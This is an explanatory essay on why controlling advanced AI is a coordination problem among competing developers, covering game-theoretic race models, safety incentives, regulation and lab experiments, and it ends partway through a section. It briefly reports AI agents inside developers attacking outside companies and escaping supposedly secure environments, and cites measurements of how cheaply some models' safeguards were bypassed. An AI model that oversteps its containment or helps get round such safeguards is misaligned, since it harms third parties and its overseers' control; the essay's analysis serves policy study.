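# Why controlling advanced AI is a coordination problem: competition, profit, open release, regulation and public opinion

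## Why controlling AI depends on more than one developer

Control of AI is the ability of developers and governments to keep AI systems doing what people intend, to prevent their misuse, and to withhold or withdraw them. Technical research on control usually deals with how one company can train, test and guard one system. But several companies in at least two countries can now build AI systems of similar ability, and they compete for the same customers. A method that makes AI safe protects the public only if all of them use it, and using it puts each company at a disadvantage to any rival that may choose not to. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if everyone cooperated, but each party believes it gains by not cooperating.

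### The developers at the frontier

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies do this, largely because of the expense. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Leading AI companies*, a running record by the research institute Epoch AI.

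Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in AI capability, and they are close together. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174.

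Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in the United States come behind these three, and both released new models in July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). Other developers include Mistral in Europe and Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. According to Axios (*Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026), Chinese models have recently closed much of the gap, and some may have fewer guardrails. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In October, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well on Epoch AI's cybersecurity measure as the best closed models (those that outsiders can use only through the developer's own service) had six to seven months earlier. On that measure, if a leading developer stopped for half a year to finish its safety work, at least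 one rival would catch up with it.

These companies differ a good deal in how careful they are. Seven outside experts graded nine of the ten companies above, all but Moonshot, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic scored highest. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one from each region, failed. No company scored above a C- on "existential safety", meaning its plans for preventing a catastrophe. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so the ranking is probably more informative than the absolute grades.

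### What control asks of each developer

A developer must do four things to keep its AI under control. It must align its models by training them to do what people intend and checking that they do. It must build safeguards that stop users from getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for example. It must secure the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. And it must be willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on choices like these.

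A technical solution to any of these tasks helps only where developers adopt it. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave way for under $300. FAR.AI then drew up a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that other developers already used. The techniques therefore existed in July 2026, but two of the four models had too few of them, and an attacker can choose the weakest model.

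Being careful also takes time and computing power. Chips running safety tests can't be used to train the next model, and rivals can sell a newer product while a developer spends an extra month testing.

A developer does not bear all the harm its failures cause. The rest is an externality, a cost or benefit of one party's action that falls on others and that the party does not take into account. In July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data and had no say in how carefully OpenAI contained its agents. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside companies from supposedly secure environments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, but expects that a more capable group of equally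 misaligned agents could do catastrophic harm.

### Two labs, two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. Suppose two labs each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a lab overall, taking into account its revenue, its market position and its share of the harm if something goes wrong. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

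| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If Lab B goes fast, Lab A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is better for Lab A in both cases, and the same is true for Lab B, so both go fast and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated.

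A prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement because good intentions and good information do not fix it. Even if Lab A knew that Lab B would be careful, it would still gain by going fast. A penalty of more than 1 for going fast changes this, provided somebody outside the two labs can impose it. The payoff for going fast then drops from 4 to below 3 if the other lab is careful, and from 2 to below 1 if the other lab also goes fast, so care is the better choice in both cases.

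The payoff when both labs are careful could rise from 3 to 5, perhaps because the labs have come to fear a disaster more, or because customers trust an industry with a clean record.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Lab A now prefers to be careful if Lab B is careful, since 5 beats 4, but it still prefers to be fast if Lab B is fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Both careful and both fast are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that Lab A assigns to Lab B being careful. The expected value of being careful is then 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, and that of being fast is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Being careful is the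 better choice when *p* is above one half. No penalty is necessary if each lab can show the other what it is doing. This is the purpose of verification, in which outsiders check that a party is keeping a commitment.

For the first table, the same sum is 1 + 2*p* for care and 2 + 2*p* for speed, so the sum for speed is higher by 1 at every level of confidence.

Two labs could race at full speed in either game, so a race alone does not reveal which game they are in. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies said that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which is also consistent with both games. Neither game's table includes what the public stands to lose, so even a level of care that suits both labs may be too low for everyone else.

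### Responsible development as a collective action problem

The argument that careful AI development poses a coordination problem for companies goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI. The paper starts from the ordinary reasons companies make safe products. Buyers avoid dangerous goods or pay less for them, and a bad reputation lasts. Courts make manufacturers pay for the injuries they cause. Regulators set minimum standards and fine companies that fall short.

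They judged all of these incentives to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model any more than passengers can inspect aviation software. Developers themselves have trouble measuring how safe a neural network is, and regulators know even less. Much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. An error in software that assesses defendants before trial, for example, harms the defendants rather than the court that bought it. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to guard against the largest disasters. Developers may leave a country that regulates strictly. And if progress came in a sudden leap, the winner might gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could react.

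With incentives this weak, competition pushes companies to cut safety work. One company trims its safety work to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others trim theirs to catch up. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but according to the paper, they avoid this outcome because regulation, liability and market pressure have already made them bear much more of the cost of their failures.

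In this argument, companies cooperate by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, while still competing in everything else. An older definition of a collective action problem requires that each party be better off defecting regardless of what the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each be better off defecting given what it expects the others to do, so their definition also covers an assurance game between labs that distrust each other.

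The paper's general rule for when to cooperate is the comparison above with letters in place of numbers. Five conditions that favour cooperation follow from it. The examples come mostly from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper. The middle column applies each condition to the assurance game. Each payoff change shown there, on its own, cuts the confidence a lab needs from one half to one third.

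| Condition | In the assurance game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: each expects the other to take care | *p* itself rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside: joint care is worth more | 5 becomes 6 | Fraud and risk staff from different firms meet to share lessons |
| Low exposure: being the only careful one costs less | 1 becomes 1.5 | The EU requires lead-free solder, so a maker that keeps using lead takes no sales there |
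| Low advantage: being the only fast one gains less | 4 becomes 3 | A non-standard USB plug fits almost nothing |
| Shared downside: joint haste is worse | 2 becomes 1.5 | After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators set up their own inspection body |

That nuclear body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the comparable scheme in the US chemicals industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the nuclear scheme is backed by a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions. If so, successful self-regulation depends partly on government enforcement.

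The paper analyses incentives and does not measure how AI companies behave. It states its assumptions openly. It treats companies as caring only about profit, though it does not claim that this is true and warns that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. It also assumes that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, though in many markets latecomers do better by learning from the pioneer. It reduces a range of behaviour to two choices, but a real company might neglect safety unintentionally or be unable to tell whether a rival has kept its word. Some of these simplifications make the problem look worse than it is. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish each other, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game.

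Askell and colleagues expected close competition to make cooperation harder, because a small lead is easy to lose and a small sacrifice of safety may be enough to gain one. Formal models of races examine this claim in detail. On this point the position in late 2026 is plainly unfavourable, since three points separated the top three companies in October.

### The case for competition

Many people regard rivalry between developers as mostly good, and it does benefit customers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe sellers competing for buyers who now have many options besides OpenAI and Anthropic. Askell and colleagues accept the general point. A price war is a collective action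 problem for sellers, and the public benefits because sellers fail to solve it.

Competition also spreads power. With many developers, no single company or government decides alone how people may use the technology, and an agreement to go slowly could become a pretext for keeping newcomers out. The theory itself gives this objection some support. A developer far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed, so the arrangement that most relieves the pressure to race may leave a single company with a great deal of power.

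Some also argue that competition makes AI safer. Amodei, who wants slower progress, describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those employers then almost always take more interest in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible where recruits or customers can see a practice and care about it. It should be weaker for precautions that outsiders can't see or that mainly benefit other people. FAR.AI's results suggest that by July 2026 the race to the top had not yet brought safeguards up to a common level.

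The last argument is that the danger is overstated, which would change the payoffs in the tables. If haste rarely leads to serious harm, two fast labs might get 3.5 each where two careful ones get 3. The labs would then have no collective action problem, and a rule requiring care would leave both worse off, though outsiders might still want one if they bore whatever harm there was. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complain that Mistral's leaders play down frontier risk in roughly this way. The US government has also leaned towards speed. President Trump gathered the heads of the big technology companies at the White House on 29 September 2026, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

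## Models of the race between developers

In the two-by-two tables above, a lab can only be careful or fast. Researchers have also built models in which developers choose how safe to be, how fast to go, or how to divide a budget between safety and speed. These models describe a race, in which each developer gains from arriving before its rivals and so has a reason to spend less time or effort on safety. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice, and then calculate how likely a disaster is under those choices.

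Nobody has measured most of the inputs to these models, so the percentages they produce are illustrations. The models are more useful for showing which facts about the industry affect the outcome, and in which direction.

### Cutting safety to keep a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first, and only its AI matters. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

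A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way gives the rival an expected value of about *s* − Δ, the probability that its AI would succeed. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Conceding is at least as good as winning when *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

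With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 0.6. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it wins (0.4 − 0.2) or concedes (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the rival could expect 0.3 from winning and only 0.25 from conceding, so it would overtake. A lead of 0.1 would cut the leader's safety to 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe. This model formalizes the claim by Askell and colleagues that close competition makes it harder to be careful.

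Information about rivals can raise the risk. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, and usually it would not. Two teams that can see they are almost level know that a tiny cut decides the race. A team that knows only its own capability, and finds that it is low, has a reason to gamble. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

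| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Doubling μ lowers the risk because it makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting. Halving enmity also lowers it. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing, even about themselves, but when enmity is low, teams that know everything about each other are safer than teams that know only about themselves. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With μ and *e* both at 1 and full information, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 percent, because the top two teams tend to be closer in skill when there are five.

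In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to two of Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, including that the team with the slightest advantage is certain to win. They add luck to the model, so that a small advantage only improves a team's chances. They find that sharing information about capabilities is then often safer than keeping it private, because many teams discover that they are far apart and compete less. Sharing remains dangerous only where small leads are highly decisive.

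Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems can cause one too, the risk rises, because the teams that are behind cut the most corners and every team is tempted to rely on the others to be careful. This version seems closer to the present industry, where several companies are selling capable models.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

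In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

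When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms still race even though the risk is so high that AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and a hurried AGI causes a catastrophe one time in five. The builder can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A firm that stands aside while a rival builds AGI faces the same danger with no chance of the prize, so it can expect −20. Each firm would rather be the builder, although they would all be better off if nobody built it. Dziuda gives the same explanation in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article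 about the research. The argument depends on the firm believing that somebody else will go ahead if it does not.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using the mathematics of investment timing. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Nuclear deterrence relies on the opposite idea, that the threat of a large enough shared catastrophe makes both sides hold back.

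If a company credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and every firm may end up better off. Competitors have reason to doubt a mere announcement, because the firm could still gain by speeding up in private. Bueno de Mesquita also thinks the model explains why executives who are racing ask for regulation. A company may support a rule that binds everybody out of self-interest, because it would no longer have to sacrifice safety to keep up.

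More money and computing power per firm always bring AGI sooner. Above the critical market size, they also make it more dangerous. Below that size, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving those that remain more support, and the researchers also see merit in a cautious public project that competes with the private ones.

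The result about the number of firms assumes that firms divide a fixed pool of resources. In practice, new firms usually bring new money, and existing firms' budgets have been growing fast. New money could pay for more safety as well as more speed, so the size of the effect in the real industry is uncertain.

### When firms would slow down by themselves

In September 2026, shortly after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. In their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the answer depends mainly on how dangerous racing is. The firms in their model make decisions continuously and can react to each other, which is more realistic than having each developer choose once, as other models do.

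Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The hazard can grow as that firm gets further above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

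Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α > β. Pacing means slowing capability growth, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In this model, paced firms move at speed *g*, staying exactly on the threshold.

If both firms pace from a level start, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β). With a discount rate of *r*, the value of all future profits per unit of current profit is

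1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both firms race, their profits grow faster, at α − β. But profits stop when disaster strikes, so a constant hazard λ works like an addition to the discount rate. The value of racing is

1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good when the number under its line is no bigger, that is, when *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β). This simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

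The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, pacing is at least as good as racing when the hazard is 0.02 or more. If the rates are yearly, that is roughly a 2 percent chance of disaster each year. With a discount rate of 0.06 and a hazard of 0.02, racing and pacing are both worth 25 times current profit. At a hazard of 0.03, racing is worth only 20 times current profit. Where the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.

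Even if both firms prefer joint pacing, they may not pace, so Fudenberg and Koh check separately whether a firm would want to deviate. Joint pacing can hold whenever the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, each firm can pace as long as the other does and race permanently after any breach. A firm that deviates then soon faces a racing rival, so it is no better off. Below this level of hazard, either firm gains by racing whatever the other does.

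Joint racing holds whenever the effective hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α. If a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will always race slows to the threshold's speed, it loses growth of (1 − *g*)α and gets nothing back, because the rival does not slow. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile, for a time, only if the hazard is greater than this loss. When both firms slow, each gets back (1 − *g*)β because its rival is less of a threat, so joint pacing is worthwhile at a lower hazard than slowing alone.

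If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the results are as follows.

| Effective hazard per year | What can last | What the firms want |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Racing only | Both prefer joint racing |
| From 0.02 to 0.05 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer joint pacing, but each races if it expects the other to |
| Above 0.05 | Pacing, but not constant racing | A leader would slow for a while even against a rival that never does |

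In the middle range of hazard the firms are in an assurance game, and confidence in each other may be enough for both to pace. In the lowest range they have no collective action problem, because both are happy to race, though the public might feel very differently. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, so both firms in their model would still prefer to race if there were a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that also killed a great many people. Firms that cared about those deaths would pace at lower levels of hazard.

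Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 0.01 and 0.025, because the firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. An industry that delays pacing may lose the option, because once capabilities are far beyond what safety work can handle, a leader prefers to keep racing. Waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would be dangerous in the meantime.

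Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies often develop models internally for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot erase. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 0.06 and a constant hazard of 0.03, pacing can survive a delay of up to nine years under their formula. At a hazard of 0.021, just above the lower cutoff, it can survive a delay of no more than ten months. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who have continuing, employee-like access to a developer's models and processes.

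However, more transparency can also discourage firms from stopping early. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 468*, discusses *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh in which a firm that stops cannot start again. In this model, a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait for proof before stopping itself. When trust is moderate, some extra transparency can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, and only very fast detection restores it. When trust is low, the firms always race until a disaster occurs.

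The main weakness of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is its assumption that both firms know where the safety threshold is. Developers have trouble measuring how safe their own models are, and two companies could agree to pace themselves and still disagree about whether they had passed the threshold. In the model, firms also can't speed up safety research by paying for it. And because there are only two firms, each knows whom to watch and punish. That would be harder with five or ten.

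### Warnings from a rival

Firms might agree to slow down if one of them found clear evidence of danger, but its competitors may not trust that evidence. In the 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two labs each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to share its evidence. A lab could slow its rival down by exaggerating a danger, so the rival has reason to suspect manipulation. The labs also wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. As a result, even compelling warnings may not lead them to act together. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself.

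This suspicion has arisen in practice. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive later described the presentation as fear-based marketing. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a different problem, which arises even when the rival believes the warning. A lab that finds a dangerous capability has probably made progress, so a rival can also infer from the warning that it may be falling behind.

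In Ding's model, the rival speeds up after some warnings if dangerous findings are a strong enough sign of progress. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. Paying labs to report dangers produces more warnings, but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. If a lab's only reason to warn is to protect itself from a shared accident, it will warn only when that protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival, and on average its warnings lower the risk. This may not hold when labs are rewarded for reporting. Public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

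### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up developers. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

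Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at each level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the better preparation reduces risk more than the longer exposure adds to it.

Two forces make the labs go faster than they would jointly choose. The first is a contest, in which the lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. The second is a hazard externality, because each lab bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds for all three. Gan measures these forces with a "hurdle", the reduction in total hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay.

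For *N* labs, a month's delay costs a lab *r* in discounting and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in lost chances of the prize. Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. The lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard it removes, so the total reduction has to be *N* times the cost:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075. At that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With these values, the hurdle for three labs is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every developer by agreement or by law, all the labs slow together. None loses ground and all the hazard counts, so the hurdle is only 0.25 percent a month. Gan also works out the cases where only one of the two forces is at work.

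| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule in the table maximizes the labs' joint value and nearly stops capability research. A milder rule that delayed the end of takeoff by at most a year would lower the risk to 47 percent. Gan also considers labs that spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent. The risk then falls to 4.1 percent under the common rule, but only to 53.6 percent when labs race, because they respond to the extra safety by racing harder.

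The share of the danger that the contest explains depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because each force amplifies the other's effect. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take bigger risks for any prize, but it has much less reason to take them without one.

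Unilateral restraint, caution by one developer that does not depend on what its rivals do, achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which achieves about 27 percent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. When the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value, rivals instead respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Gan is therefore less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one firm's commitment can do.

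All of these figures describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and then chose κ to reproduce it. The calculation therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other forces can't explain, even if labs race for another reason, such as believing that the danger is small.

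The results depend heavily on the assumed level of danger. If racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the risk from racing is below about 12 percent, the labs would spend more than half of their computing power on research even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for very bad outcomes. Those estimates should be lower than Gan's 75 percent because they do not assume a takeoff at full speed, but the difference is large enough to leave the contest's importance in doubt. The model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers during takeoff and any harm to people outside the industry.

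### Where the assumptions decide the answer

In all four main models, developers can end up taking more risk than they would choose together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, constant racing has this effect only when the danger is in a middle range. A stronger reward for getting ahead pushes developers towards more risk, whether it is modelled as enmity, growth in a firm's own profits or the odds of winning a prize. The models differ much more on how the number of firms affects risk.

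In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, danger increases with the number of firms. Gan finds the same in the baseline scenario, where each lab spends 11 percent of its computing power on capability research if there are two labs, 50 percent if there are three and 95 percent if there are four. But Polborn had found earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), that the danger is greatest with two firms, at least when firms value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe. In Polborn's model, each firm decides how much to restrain its technology, and the least restrained firm determines the risk for everyone. The gain from loosening restraint is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of firms. This is 0.25 for two firms and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more firms.

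Polborn also helped build the 2026 model, so the disagreement comes from different assumptions rather than rival schools of thought. Firms in the 2026 model divide a fixed budget, while in the 2025 model the only drawback of restraint for a firm is a weaker product. A single developer would still be safer than two in both Polborn's and Gan's models. Beyond that, these models give little support for any particular number of companies, and a merger that left two strong rivals could reduce safety.

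The size of the prize may matter more than the number of firms competing for it. In Gan's model, racing labs run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, which falls to 49 percent if a head start is half as valuable. In Polborn's model, firms abandon all restraint if a small advantage is decisive enough, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe. A small lead seems to be worth fairly little in the present market, since the leading models are close in capability and customers can switch between them. That could change if recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, allowed a small lead to grow until nobody could catch up. Developers who expect this already have a reason to race.

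The models also differ on whether a developer can protect itself by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can, because the danger depends on the most advanced system and the leader makes that system safer by slowing down. A high hazard therefore rules out constant racing in that model. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that drops out remains exposed to whatever its rivals build, so the race continues even when the prospect of disaster makes AGI worthless to everyone. The situation in late 2026 seems closer to the second model, because three companies are close together at the frontier and a leader that slowed down would soon be overtaken.

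Competition can even make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay a launch to free-ride on the lessons of a rival's experience. Premature launches become more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar. A firm also has a reason to hurry if it expects the first to launch to take the market.

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly and act on them. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by having people and AI models play small race games in the laboratory.

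## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

Companies may copy whatever seems to be working for others instead of calculating their own interests. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of behaviour. Its players follow simple rules, called strategies, and tend to switch to the strategies of players who earn more. Researchers then calculate which strategies become common.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues applied this method to a race between two developers. A safe developer moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed *s* but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Suppose the prize for winning is close and much larger than any income along the way. If both developers make the same choice, each can expect half the prize, before allowing for setbacks. If both are unsafe, they finish *s* times sooner but keep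 their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns *s*(1 − *p*) times as much per unit of time as if both were safe. Both are therefore better off being safe when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe behaviour spreads only at a higher level of risk. Measured in prizes per safe race, a safe developer earns ½ against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns *s*(1 − *p*) against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, safe developers earn more on average only when ½ > 1.5*s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

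With *s* = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off if all were safe but imitation leads them all to be unsafe. They argue that regulation could do harm below 33 percent, because developers gain from taking the risk. But they measure only the developers' welfare, so a rule that protected the public might still be worthwhile.

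### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race for money. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw the other's choice and who was ahead.

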